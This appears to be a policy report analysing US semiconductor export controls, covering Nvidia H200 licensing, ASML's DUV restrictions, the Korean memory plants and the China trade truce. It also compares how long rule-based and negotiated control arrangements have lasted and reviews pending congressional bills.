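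SK Hynix has linked the second request to an investment in the United States. Its American subsidiary, Solidigm, plans to spend about $45 billion on two NAND plants in Marcy, New York, and possibly $100 billion over time. It says it needs the income from a larger Dalian plant to help pay for them. Solidigm executives have met Commerce officials nearly ten times since late August. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick seemed enthusiastic at the first meeting, according to one of Reuters' sources. In late October Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, still opposed sending more American tools to expand or upgrade Chinese plants, though BIS had not formally refused.

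Even if BIS agreed, the Treasury would have to waive its limits on American investment in China. Treasury officials were waiting for BIS to decide. The company also has a deadline, because a federal tax credit for the New York plants expires at the end of 2026.

No settlement appears to have become public since then. *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea* (Lee, 2026), published on 2 December, still starts from the dispute reported in November. Less is known about Samsung's licence for 2027.

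The Gulf agreements have also influenced how Washington negotiates with South Korea over chips. The AI Diffusion Rule had treated South Korea as a close ally. Bauerle Danzman writes that Commerce officials now cite the Gulf deals as the template, and their conditions for selling chips to South Korea include investment in American data centres.

### The Dutch and Japanese controls on chipmaking tools

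Lithography machines use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which chip makers need for the most advanced chips. It also sells older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. According to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), the Dutch government blocked ASML's first EUV sale to China in 2019 under heavy American pressure. Chinese chip makers bought DUV machines instead.

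In January 2023 the United States, the Netherlands and Japan reached an understanding to restrict some of this older equipment too. They did not publish its terms, so the clearest evidence of them is what each government did next. Japan brought more chipmaking equipment under its own export licensing that year. The Dutch government required ASML to get a licence to export its NXT:2000 series and more advanced DUV machines.

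In October 2023 the United States went beyond the Dutch rules by restricting shipments of two less advanced ASML models, the 1970i and 1980i, on the ground that they contained American parts. ASML then struggled to get permits in both countries, and Dutch members of parliament asked what the American rule meant for their country's sovereignty. In September 2024 the Dutch government added both models to its own licensing rules, using the American wording on lithography, according to tportal's *Nizozemska od SAD-a preuzima kontrolu izvoza strojeva za proizvodnju čipova*. This gave Washington the restriction it wanted while returning the decision on each sale to the Dutch government. The Netherlands widened its controls again in April 2025.

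ASML's trade with China continued throughout this period. Chinese companies bought more than $13 billion of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, and China provided 33 per cent of ASML's €32.7 billion revenue in 2025. Chinese engineers have used these machines to make advanced chips, including Huawei's Ascend AI chips, by exposing each wafer several times. The process costs more and wastes more chips, but it has let Huawei get around the block on EUV machines. China's share of ASML's sales fell to 19 per cent in the first quarter of 2026 and 14 per cent in the second, according to the Russian technology site CNews. Stricter controls and earlier stockpiling may both have contributed, since China's two leading memory-chip makers have already bought enough machines for three years of expansion.

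### Requests over servicing

ASML's machines need regular maintenance, so the United States can restrict their use even after delivery. More than 300 of the company's DUV machines are thought to be running in China. Without ASML's engineers, the share of usable chips from a Chinese plant would start to fall within 12 to 18 months, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026).

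By early 2024 American officials were asking the Dutch government to stop ASML from servicing some equipment it had already sold. LeapRate's *ASML to Align With US Requests Regarding China Exports* reported that the Dutch government was reluctant to impose a general ban and would probably approve some servicing requests more slowly and refuse others more quickly. That April ASML's departing chief executive, Peter Wennink, said the company could not use controlled American spare parts on a limited number of systems but could service everything else, according to Asia Financial's *ASML Will Not Service Some China Equipment, Outgoing CEO Hints*.

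Washington raised the subject again in 2026, seeking a near-total ban on DUV sales and servicing. It pointed to the MATCH Act, a bill in Congress that would impose such a ban if allies did not. The Dutch government rejected the bill in November and said it preferred to judge licences case by case.

American officials also depend on the Dutch for enforcement. In mid-2026 Lutnick told ASML's leaders that one of the company's EUV machines might have reached China. ASML replied that it had none there, and American officials declined to show Bloomberg any evidence. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, said Dutch customs would be responsible for any investigation and that his government had not started one, according to Hindustan Times' *US tells Dutch chipmaker ASML it's concerned*.

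### Who can end each arrangement

| Arrangement | Legal form in late 2026 | Who can end it | End date |
|---|---|---|---|
| G42 and Core42 chip purchases | BIS's approved list | BIS | 6 April 2027 |
| Humain chip purchases | BIS licence | BIS | Not public |
| SK Hynix and Samsung tools for China | Annual BIS licences | BIS | End of 2026 |
| Limits on ASML's sales to China | Dutch licensing rules | Dutch government | None announced |

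The Netherlands could write its understanding with Washington into Dutch law because ASML is a Dutch company. South Korea could not do the same for Samsung and SK Hynix, because the tools they want to send to China are subject to American law. When the Commerce Department changed its position in 2025, the companies could only apply for whatever authorization it offered next.

The comparison slightly favours the Dutch arrangement, because it restricts trade with China while the Korean one permits it. An administration that wants less chipmaking in China has reason to keep the Dutch controls and cut back the Korean permissions. But the Dutch government had reasons to loosen the controls, including ASML's revenue and protests from Beijing. Bauerle Danzman asked in June why the Dutch would keep giving up sales while Washington itself sold AI chips to China. The DUV licences that Mark Rutte's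 government introduced in 2023 were still in place under Rob Jetten's government in November 2026.

Dutch control of the licences has also limited what Washington can get. The Dutch government adopted the American restriction on the 1970i and 1980i after 11 months, but it has not imposed a general ban on servicing despite more than two years of requests.

The Gulf states have no comparable hold over Nvidia's chips, which remain subject to American law wherever they go. Their best protection is the number of American companies involved. Closing the Abu Dhabi campus to new chips would hurt OpenAI and Oracle, which are helping to build it, as well as G42. But BIS could let G42's authorisation expire in April without affecting OpenAI's or Oracle's.

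## Which arrangements lasted, and why

Across the cases, whether BIS could end an arrangement on its own predicts how long it lasted better than whether it began as a rule or a deal. BIS could end G42's chip purchases on its own, for example, but it has no power to end the Dutch controls on ASML. Published rules kept their wording much longer than deals did, but they did not keep their original strictness much longer.

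### Sixteen arrangements compared

The table gives durations in months up to 5 December 2026, rounded to the nearest month. A plus sign marks an arrangement that was still running then. A range appears where only the year or an approximate date is known. The three measures work slightly differently for permissions and restrictions:

- **Text** is the time until someone withdrew or replaced the written terms.
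- **Permission** is the time in which exporters could use a deal that opened trade. For a restriction, it is the time before the government first relaxed it.
- **Trade** is the time between the first and last known deliveries. For a restriction, it is the time before the restricted goods lawfully reached China.

| Arrangement | Kind | Legal form | Start | First major change | End | Text | Permission | Trade |
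|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom | Mixed | Unwritten agreement, national laws | Jan 1950 | By Jan 1952 | Mar 1994 | 531 | Varied by item | Varied by item |
| China differential | Mixed | Separate CoCom controls | 1952 | May 1957 | 1957 | About 60 | About 60 | Under 60 |
| Computer speed limit | Rule | Regulation | Jan 1996 | Jul 1999 | Apr 2006 | 123 | 42 | Unknown |
| Satellite launches from China | Deal | Trade agreements, presidential waivers | Jan 1989 | Feb 1990 | Dec 2001 | 155 | 122 | About 108 |
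| Satellite statute | Rule | Act of Congress | Mar 1999 | None | Jan 2013 | 166 | 188 | Not resumed by 2014 |
| Satellite bargain of 2000 | Deal | Exchange of promises | Nov 2000 | None | Sep 2001 | 9 | Up to 9 | 0 |
| ZTE's first settlement | Deal | Settlement with BIS | Mar 2017 | None | Apr 2018 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| ZTE's second settlement | Deal | Settlement with BIS | Jun 2018 | None | Running | 102+ | 101+ | 89+ |
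| Huawei suppliers' licences | Neither | Individual licences | Nov 2020 | None | May 2024 | None published | 42 | Up to 42 |
| Chip limit of 2022 | Rule | Regulation | Oct 2022 | Oct 2023 | Running | 50+ | 39 | 43–45 |
| AI Diffusion Rule | Rule | Regulation | Jan 2025 | May 2025 | Nov 2026 | 22 | 0 | 0 |
| H20 revenue deal | Deal | Unpublished terms, licences | Aug 2025 | None | Running | None published | 16+ | Up to 3 |
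| H200 sales | Deal | Regulation, tariff, licences | Jan 2026 | None | Running | 11+ | 11+ | 4–6 |
| UAE chip access | Deal | Licences, then an approved list | Nov 2025 | Jul 2026 | Running | 5+ | 13+ | Not published |
| Korean plants' open-ended status | Deal | BIS list of approved companies | 2023 | None | Dec 2025 | 24–36 | 24–36 | 36–47+ |
| Dutch limits on ASML | Deal | Dutch licensing rules | 2023 | Sep 2024 | Running | 36–47+ | 36–47+ | Sales continued |

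Classifying several of these arrangements required judgment. CoCom and its China differential count as mixed because members bargained over the lists, and each government then applied them to all its exporters. The Huawei licences count as neither a rule nor a deal because Huawei promised nothing in return. Wassenaar is left out because its members decide their own sales.

The text figure for the satellite launches counts two successive trade agreements as one, despite a gap of about two months in early 1995. The permission figure runs from the first waiver to February 2000, when the State Department stopped processing licences, and includes about 14 months of missile sanctions. The computer limit is counted as ending in 2006, when BIS replaced its unit of measurement. The chip limit is counted as continuing because the 2023 revision kept its figure of 4,800. For the satellite statute, the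 permission figure is longer than the text figure because most satellites stayed under the old controls for 22 months after Congress repealed the requirement. Equipment kept reaching the Korean plants after their open-ended status ended because BIS replaced that status with annual licences.

The table's sixteen entries come from seven histories and are not a random sample. Historians and reporters write about arrangements that last for decades or collapse in public, but rarely about deals that run quietly to their agreed end, so the table probably understates how often that happens. The entries are also mostly American. The same few officials made most of the chip decisions of 2025 and 2026, often in response to the same dispute with China, so these decisions are not independent evidence.

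### Do rules outlast deals?

Rules kept the same text for longer than negotiated deals did. Among the three rules and six deals in the table that began before 2025, the median rule kept its text for 123 months, just over ten years, and the median deal for about three years. The rules remain well ahead whether CoCom is counted as a rule or a deal.

The gap between rules and deals almost disappears when measured by what exporters were permitted to do. The median rule kept its original strictness for 42 months, and the median deal provided about 36 months of usable permission. With only nine cases, that difference is not meaningful. Officials can loosen a rule without removing it from the regulations, by raising a numerical limit or softening a review policy. Washington first raised the computer limit after three and a half years, and moved the H200 to case-by-case review after a little more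 than three. Deals in the table more often ran unchanged until somebody ended them.

In individual cases, the label "negotiated" or "rules-based" can be a poor guide for exporters to how long an arrangement will last. BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule with exact figures for every country, but no one ever had to comply with them. The satellite launches required a president's signature for each project or group of projects, yet they continued for about a decade, through the Tiananmen sanctions, two rounds of missile sanctions and a change of party in the White House. ZTE's second settlement has remained in place for more than eight years after the trade talks that produced it.

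The newest deals look short partly because no deal made in 2025 or later could have reached 24 months by 5 December 2026. But their age does not explain how briefly trade under them lasted. On the available evidence, licensed H20 sales lasted at most three months and H200 deliveries at most six, although Washington had withdrawn neither permission.

Research on international agreements has addressed a similar question with far more cases. The United States can make a treaty, which needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, or an executive agreement, which usually rests on a law Congress has already passed. Nyarko's *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* compared how long 7,966 of these agreements stayed in force between 1982 and 2012. For a typical agreement, the estimated chance of ending within that period was 15 per cent for a treaty and 50 per cent for an executive agreement. The gap remained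 after allowing for the president, the subject, the partner country and the president's support in the Senate. Nyarko argues that a president who goes to the trouble of winning a Senate vote shows that the promise is serious.

In *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, Koremenos (2019) replied that Nyarko had ignored how long each agreement was meant to last. In a sample of 76 agreements involving the United States, executive agreements more often dealt with unpredictable conditions and more often had an end date. A fixed term can make cooperation possible. The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 divided exports among producing countries. Brazil and Colombia wanted to keep their large shares, while African producers expected to grow. Both sides could accept a temporary division, and members revised the shares in 1968, 1976 and 1983.

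The objection applies to several deals in the table. The 1989 satellite launch agreement had a six-year term, and the two governments replaced it soon after it expired. If ZTE's settlement ends in June 2028 with no penalty, it will have worked as intended. Neither study covers export controls, and none of the sixteen arrangements was a treaty, but the research gives some support to the idea that commitments last longer when the parties have to give something up to make them.

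### Five explanations

Except for statutes, legal form alone explains little about how long an arrangement lasted. The satellite law kept its text for almost 14 years despite several attempts to change it. Regulations gave no comparable protection against change, and CoCom ran for 44 years without a treaty. A regulation can also lose its effect without being repealed. Bauerle Danzman cites a Biden-era ban on Chinese and Russian hardware and software in the American car supply chain. It remains on the books, but by her account the Commerce Department has lost much of its capacity to enforce it.

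The number of bodies that must agree to a change better explains why some arrangements lasted, including the satellite statute. BIS could end the AI Diffusion Rule, the Huawei licences and the Korean plants' status on its own, and it ended each within about three and a half years. Only Congress could repeal the satellite statute, and only the Dutch government can drop the ASML controls.

Three cases do not fit this pattern well. BIS could have raised the chip limit at any time in the past four years, and it could have restored its ban on ZTE by finding a breach. Britain stopped applying the China differential without anyone's consent, so a common rule restrains a government only while that government accepts it.

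Requiring many bodies to agree also slows changes to controls. According to CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, Wassenaar takes an average of three years to adopt or revise a control. By contrast, about a year after its first chip rule, BIS closed the gap that had let Nvidia sell the A800.

The need for several parties' consent protects a restriction but can endanger a trade. H200 sales needed BIS to issue licences, Beijing to admit the chips and Nvidia to ship them, and any of the three could stop the sales. The satellite launches needed at least as many consents, but both governments and the satellite makers gained from them. *Persistent Unilateral Action*, a formal model of presidential decisions, suggests why those gains matter. A president's decision can outlast the president if it strengthens interest groups that will defend it. Hughes and Martin Marietta lobbied for the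 launches in 1993. No company had built a business on the AI Diffusion Rule when Trump returned to office, and the chip industry wanted it withdrawn.

The computer limit rose because ordinary machines kept overtaking it. Triolo, in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, criticises the chip controls as outdated too. In October 2022 BIS treated logic chips made with 16- and 14-nanometre processes as advanced, when leading manufacturers had already moved to 7 and 5 nanometres. BIS has nevertheless left its 4,800 limit in place.

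New technology can also lead officials to tighten a control. Triolo points out that the H20 suited inference (running trained models), which was becoming more important in AI when BIS restricted the chip in April 2025. Obsolescence therefore helps explain why officials revisit a limit, but an exporter cannot predict from it whether they will loosen or tighten that limit.

The other side's compliance matters most for deals with explicit terms. ZTE's false letters ended its first settlement, and a Chinese company's missile exports ended the 2000 satellite deal. But a breach only gives officials grounds to end a deal, and Washington often tolerated breaches when it wanted a deal to continue. In 1997 it found that China had broken the launch pricing rules and still let the launches continue. The scandal that did most to end the launches concerned American companies' conduct.

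Controls tied to trade talks were the shortest-lived. In 2025 the Trump administration restricted exports of chip design software and ethane, a gas used to make petrochemicals. Just Security's *Export Controls and U.S. Trade Policy* describes these restrictions as an effort to gain leverage before talks in June, after which Washington agreed to lift them. American officials presented the end of the three-month restriction on H20 chips as part of the bargain, but Chinese officials said Washington had acted alone and they had not asked for it. Without an agreed account of what each side gave, neither can easily accuse the other of breaking the deal.

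Linking an arrangement to other issues does not always shorten it. The satellite launches were tied to China's missile exports from 1991, and ZTE's second settlement began as a favour during trade talks. The controls that ended within weeks were those Washington had imposed to trade them away.

### The case against bargaining, and the case for it

Critics argue that deals do damage even when they last. Bauerle Danzman's main argument is that if BIS decides each sale on its own facts, a company gains more from access to officials than from better products or careful compliance. Nvidia's spending on federal lobbying rose nearly sevenfold between 2024 and 2025, which fits her argument but does not show that the money came out of research. Companies lobby over published rules too, as computer makers did before the government raised their limit in 2002. But a higher general limit also helped their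 competitors, whereas a licence helps the company that holds it.

Her second point is that under the AI Diffusion Rule, each allied government could read its terms in the Federal Register, whereas now each has to negotiate, and Washington may bring in unrelated disputes. In March 2026 Trump threatened to cut off trade with Spain because it would not let American forces use joint bases for strikes on Iran. CSIS adds that allies fear they will be left enforcing controls that Washington has traded away. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) criticizes both recent administrations on similar grounds, because allies that make chips and chipmaking tools need a stable American position in order to plan.

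So far the Dutch case only partly supports this. The Netherlands has kept its controls on ASML while Washington licensed H200 sales to China, but it has refused the wider ban on sales and servicing that American officials want. Nobody knows whether the Dutch would have agreed to more if Washington had not been licensing chip sales.

CSIS also claims, wrongly, that the United States never bargained with export controls in the past. Washington allowed the satellite launches in return for quotas, minimum prices and later promises about missiles. Critics have a stronger case when they object to what Washington now accepts in return. The promises about missiles addressed the same danger as the controls, whereas a 15 per cent share of H20 revenue does not reduce the risk from the chips.

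Defenders reply that fixed controls don't suit a fast-moving industry, the reason Kessler gave when BIS changed its H200 policy. A BIS spokesperson, quoted in the Associated Press's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026), argued that the H200 licences rest on a published rule with "significant additional national security-related requirements." BIS cleared only about a quarter of the chips that Nvidia and AMD asked to send, which gives this argument some support. On this view, case-by-case review lets officials allow sales of older chips, refuse suspicious buyers and withdraw approval if China misbehaves.

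Huang took the market-share argument further in April 2026, when he told a podcaster that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). He had an obvious interest in saying so, but evidence from outside Nvidia supports part of the argument. CSIS reports that when Washington cut off chip design software in 2025, Beijing moved funding to domestic developers. Beijing's sense of urgency continued after Washington lifted the restriction a few weeks later.

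That episode also supports the critics, because a brief and reversible restriction had a lasting effect. Just Security's *Trump's Chip Strategy Needs Recalibration* argues that the repeated reversals over the H20 gave Chinese customers strong reason to turn to suppliers such as Huawei, whose deliveries do not depend on Washington. If so, American companies may lose customers because of unpredictable policy even while sales are legal. The H200 figures are consistent with this, although Beijing's import restrictions probably mattered more.

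Much of the defenders' case is for moving the limits, which does not require a deal. Triolo proposes a sliding scale, under which BIS would let American companies sell China chips a certain distance behind the best ones and update that distance as technology improves. BIS could publish the scale and apply it to every exporter. The government did something similar with computers from 1999 to 2002, although GAO found its reasons weak.

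Published rules give officials less leverage, because leverage depends on their freedom to refuse. That freedom also makes what they offer less valuable. Nvidia's Chinese customers could not count on H200 deliveries continuing, so they had less reason to give up domestic chips in return. ZTE's second settlement reduced this problem by limiting what BIS could do while ZTE complied.

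## How a loosened control is reversed

Officials who are free to refuse a licence can usually also take back a permission they have already given. BIS can do this in an afternoon without telling the public, while Congress usually needs many months. The quick routes are generally the easiest to undo:

| Route | Who acts | How fast | Notice | What undoes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving applications undecided | BIS | At once | None | BIS starts deciding again |
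| Letter to one company | BIS | Same day | The letter, or a call and then a letter | BIS withdraws it or grants licences |
| Revoking or suspending licences | BIS | Same day | None required | BIS lifts the suspension or issues new licences |
| Entity List entry | Officials from several departments, by majority vote | Days | None required | A unanimous vote of the same officials |
| Rule restoring a presumption of denial | BIS, after notice to two committees of Congress | Weeks | Publication, often a few days ahead | Another rule |
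| Expiry of a suspension | Nobody | On the set date | The date itself | Another rule |
| Statute | Congress and the President | Months or years | Public debate | Another statute |

ECRA bars ordinary judicial review, so a company has much the same poor prospects in court whichever route officials take, unless it is challenging a statute. The bar also covers the provision that lets a judge order a late agency to act, so an exporter can't easily sue over an unanswered application.

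A company can challenge a statute as unconstitutional, but the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce. Khawam (2026), in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, points out that courts have never struck down Congress's similar procedure for reviewing arms sales.

### What each route would do to the H200 licences

BIS's licences for the H200 were still valid in early December 2026, although Nvidia had stopped using them. Little would have changed if BIS had left new applications undecided, because Beijing had let in far fewer chips than BIS had approved. Nvidia's published sales suggest it had delivered no more than about 130,000 chips by late October.

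A letter from BIS to Nvidia would add little, because the H200 already needs a licence. BIS could send one, as it did for the H20, if Nvidia designed another chip to fall below the published limits.

Revocation would end the permission at once, as it did for Intel's and Qualcomm's sales to Huawei in 2024. BIS could also keep the licences and tighten their conditions without consulting Nvidia or its Chinese buyers, although the buyers had a chance to influence the existing conditions. Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, told a congressional committee that the Commerce Department showed the company its proposed conditions in early 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026). Nvidia passed them to Alibaba and ByteDance, which sent back edits. It is not clear whether the department accepted any.

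An Entity List entry would restrict sales to one buyer rather than sales of one product. If officials listed Alibaba, Nvidia could no longer certify that every party to the sale was off the list, as the January 2026 rule requires. The entry could also cover everything else Alibaba buys under American export rules. Officials from the Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes Treasury departments vote on entries. Adding an organisation takes a majority and removing it takes unanimity, so one department can keep a company on the list. A listing does not guarantee that deliveries stop. Khaleej Times repeats a Reuters report that a Chinese university with close ties to the army bought H200s in October 2026 although it was on a US export blacklist.

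BIS could also restore the presumption of denial for everyone. BIS took 36 days to issue the January rule after Trump announced the H200 sales, and reversing it might be quicker because officials already have the old wording. But a review policy governs how BIS judges applications, so BIS would have to revoke existing licences separately.

Waiting for the permission to expire would take years. BIS gave the January rule no end date, and its licences generally last four years, so the licences it issued in early 2026 would run until 2030.

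### The Affiliates Rule and the trade truce

The clearest current example of a snapback is the Affiliates Rule, which BIS wrote to stop listed companies from buying through legally separate subsidiaries. The rule treats a foreign company as listed if listed organisations own at least half of it, directly or indirectly. For example, if one listed company owns 30 per cent of a distributor in Norland and another owns 25 per cent, the distributor needs the same licences as its owners, and the stricter terms apply if theirs differ (Mondaq, 2026).

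*Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025) took effect on 29 September 2025, the day before the Federal Register published it. Trump and Xi met in Busan on 30 October. Washington agreed to suspend the rule, and Beijing agreed to suspend its latest controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics.

The Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, announced the suspension before BIS did, in a television interview on 30 October, and the White House confirmed it on 1 November, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff (2025). The suspension began on 10 November, so exporters still had to obey the rule for 11 days after the announcement. The rule had been in force for 42 days when it was suspended.

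The Bureau of Industry and Security issued one document with instructions to remove the rule's changes from the regulations in November 2025 and to put them back on 10 November 2026. The restriction would therefore have returned without a new decision, even if officials had disagreed or forgotten to act.

The United States extended its suspension of the Affiliates Rule to 10 January 2027. Bessent announced on 24 September 2026 that the truce would run until that date. BIS issued the rule needed to extend the suspension on 5 November, four days before it was due to end, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). For the six weeks in between, exporters had only Bessent's announcement to assure them that the Affiliates Rule would remain suspended.

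Crowell & Moring also advises that one of the rule's warning signs still applies during the suspension, so exporters must investigate when they know that a listed party owns part of a customer but don't know how much. That advice is hard to reconcile with BIS's 2025 document, which suspended all the rule's changes. Exporters still have good reason to collect the ownership information, because they would need it as soon as the rule returned.

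China has suspended restrictions of its own to match:

| Suspended measure | Announced | Suspended until |
|---|---|---|
| US Affiliates Rule | September 2025 | 10 January 2027 |
| China's wider rare earth controls, with controls on some industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology | October 2025 | 10 January 2027 |
| China's ban on sending gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the US, with stricter reviews of graphite | December 2024 | 27 January 2027 |

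The October rare earth controls were the broadest. They covered technology in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of the value (Tom's Hardware, *China suspends rare-earth export control measures*, 2025). China extended their suspension on 9 November 2026 (The Straits Times, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026). In 2025 it also promised to issue general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to American users and their suppliers (National Law Review, 2025).

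China has kept the system behind these concessions. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told Voice of America in *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) that China's general licensing requirements and its ban on exports to American military users remain. Beijing can therefore slow individual shipments without formally ending the truce, just as BIS can by leaving applications undecided.

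The main suspensions end on the same day, so a government that lets its own restriction return can expect the other's to return too. This has kept the suspensions in place for 13 months, but the second term is only two months, compared with a year for the first. On 25 November Washington announced plans for a 20 per cent tariff on China over excess manufacturing capacity, and China's commerce ministry said it reserved the right to respond. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November and were expected to meet again in Miami in December.

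If the talks fail and the Affiliates Rule returns, it would not end most H200 sales. The rule counts ownership by companies on the Entity List, on a BIS list of military end users, or on certain Treasury sanctions lists. Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD are on a Pentagon list that the rule does not count.

### The failure of the GAIN AI Act

Congress first tried to limit these chip sales by statute in 2025, through the GAIN AI Act. According to Mondaq's *"America First" For AI Chips*, the act would have required exporters to certify that they had offered the chips to American buyers first, had no backlog of American orders, and were not giving foreign buyers better terms. Exporters would also have had to certify that the foreign buyers would not use the chips to compete with American companies outside their home market.

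The Senate passed the act on 9 October 2025 as part of its version of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. The House version had no such provision, because a similar proposal never reached a vote there. Khawam reports that the White House and Nvidia lobbied against the act. Negotiators from the two chambers left it out of the final text released on 7 December, according to Mondaq's *Congress Moves Forward With AI Measures In Key Defense Legislation* (2025). The next day Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to China.

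Senator Jim Banks, the act's sponsor, still got part of what he wanted. His office's *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) says that the January H200 rule adopted the act's core principles. The rule's condition about American orders does resemble the act, but BIS can remove it at any time, whereas only Congress could have changed the act.

### The three bills in the 2026 defence bill

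Senators tried again in July 2026 by adding three bills to their version of the defence bill. All three were still in the package in early December, after the scandal over Nvidia's chief executive had increased support for them. Senator Tim Scott, the Banking Committee chairman and the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, approved them on 3 December. Maggie Eastland reported for Bloomberg the next day that the bills had changed little in the negotiations. As of 5 December, negotiators had not released the final text and neither chamber had voted on it.

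**The AI OVERWATCH Act** would ban sales of the strongest chips to China and make BIS justify licences for weaker ones to Congress. Its scope and length have changed from version to version:

| Version | Chips banned for China | Length | Chips like the H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| House committee, January 2026 | Stronger than the H200, and many new models | Thresholds fixed for at least 24 months | 30 days' notice to Congress, which could pass a resolution against the sale |
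| Senate bill, April 2026 | Much the same | Thresholds fixed for at least 24 months | 30 days' notice with detailed certifications |
| Senate defence bill, July 2026 | "Most advanced" chips | 18 months | Certifications to Congress |
| Final package, as reported in December 2026 | Chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell | At least 18 months | Text not released |

Senators shortened the ban from two years to 18 months before adding it to the defence bill, according to a news report reprinted in *Tech* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026).

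The April version shows how such a law could end the H200 trade without banning the chip. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) would have banned chips with a TPP of at least 21,000, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 21. The H200 meets neither test, but the bill would also have terminated every existing licence to send covered chips to China, including those for the H200.

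BIS would then have had to refuse new applications until 14 days after the Commerce Department sent Congress a strategy for winning the AI race. Each later licence would have needed 30 days' notice, so H200 sales could not have resumed until at least 44 days after the strategy was sent. The department would have written the strategy itself, so it could have shortened or prolonged the freeze.

The certifications would have been a bigger obstacle, because BIS would have had to certify that there were enforceable ways to ensure the buyer had not supported, and would not support, China's military or intelligence services. It could hardly do that for Tencent or Alibaba while the Pentagon lists them as military companies. The July version seems milder. Banks's office describes certifications about American supply, existing rules on users, and remote access, which resemble the conditions BIS already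 sets. The office's list of key provisions does not mention terminating licences, so the H200 licences may survive if the final text follows that version.

The April version also tried to stop makers from designing chips to fit under the limits by banning any data-centre chip first marketed after 1 January 2026 that met lower thresholds. These thresholds match BIS's main limit and its grey zone. A new chip with the H20's figures would still have escaped the ban, but it would probably have needed a licence and notice to Congress under a separate test of memory speed.

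The 30-day review in the House version is modelled on the law on arms sales. Khawam counts about 300 resolutions against arms sales since the 1970s, none of which stopped a sale, because Congress needs a two-thirds majority to overcome a veto. The informal stage before the formal notice matters more, because if a senior committee member objects, the State Department generally holds the sale back while it negotiates. A similar practice might develop for chip sales, which would let a few members of Congress delay licences that Congress as a whole could not block.

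The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require a way to track exported AI chips or monitor stocks of them, so that officials could detect diversion to China. Chip makers had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that smaller cloud companies abroad would have to use its software, which can show where chips are for US government audits. The announcement weakens the claim that tracking is infeasible, but it doesn't answer the objection that a determined smuggler might defeat it.

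Under the MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking machines, American officials would first negotiate with allies such as the Netherlands and Japan, then impose controls on foreign toolmakers if the talks failed. Earlier drafts banned ASML and other toolmakers from servicing restricted machines already in China, but negotiators softened this to a requirement for American permission.

The bills still needed votes in both chambers and the President's signature. Trump had not endorsed them, and his AI adviser David Sacks opposed the OVERWATCH Act in January 2026. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that by November the White House had added provisions on overseas data centres to that bill. Nvidia and AMD lobbied the administration to get the restrictions dropped, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA, AMD Reportedly Push Trump To Ease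 China Restrictions In Defense Bill*.

In *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (Marketplace, 2026), Darrell West of the Brookings Institution says Trump would have to sign almost anything in the defence bill because he wants more military spending and money for the war with Iran. That is likely but not certain, because Trump vetoed the defence bill in December 2020, though Congress overrode him.

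### Delivered chips and rented computing

None of these routes brings back a chip that has reached its buyer. BIS can recall cargo still at sea, but it can't collect processors from a data centre in Shenzhen. ASML's machines still depend on the company's engineers after delivery, while AI chips depend much less on their makers' engineers.

Old chips also stay useful for years. According to FDD Action's *S. 4456, AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek relied on chips of the Nvidia A100 generation, or on rentals abroad, for its flagship models. A reversal therefore limits only the computing power China adds afterward, and chips sold during a brief opening can matter long after officials close it.

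Rented computing is different because the chips stay in the operator's data centre. If BIS refuses a data centre the licence required by its November 2026 rule, the operator has to cut back its Chinese customers. The Remote Access Security Act would go further by letting the Commerce Department require licences for remote access itself when the use could seriously threaten national security (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). Even then, a Chinese customer that had already trained a model on rented chips could keep a copy of it.

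A government that wants to be able to reverse its decision would do better to let Chinese companies rent chips than to sell chips to them. In the past two years Washington has come close to doing the opposite, licensing H200 sales to China and then restricting rentals in South-East Asia.

### The argument over a statutory ban

A congressman who voted for the 1998 satellite statute makes the most direct case against the bills. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), he argues that the statute encouraged foreign makers to build "ITAR-free" satellites and that the bills would likewise push chip buyers to other suppliers. He notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

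The satellite comparison fits the MATCH and Chip Security Acts better than the OVERWATCH ban. The 1998 satellite statute covered sales to allies, who could buy similar satellites in Europe. The MATCH and Chip Security Acts would put new burdens on allied toolmakers and on buyers around the world. The OVERWATCH ban applies to China and a few other countries, and the bill's April version would have made it easier for trusted American companies to use their own chips elsewhere.

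Huawei's growth is also weak evidence against a ban. Huawei shipped those chips while BIS was approving H200s and Beijing was keeping most of them out, so American restrictions cannot have been the only cause. Still, Chinese chip makers gain from any policy that keeps Nvidia out of China, whichever government adopts it. The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* calls this the strongest argument the bills' supporters have yet to answer.

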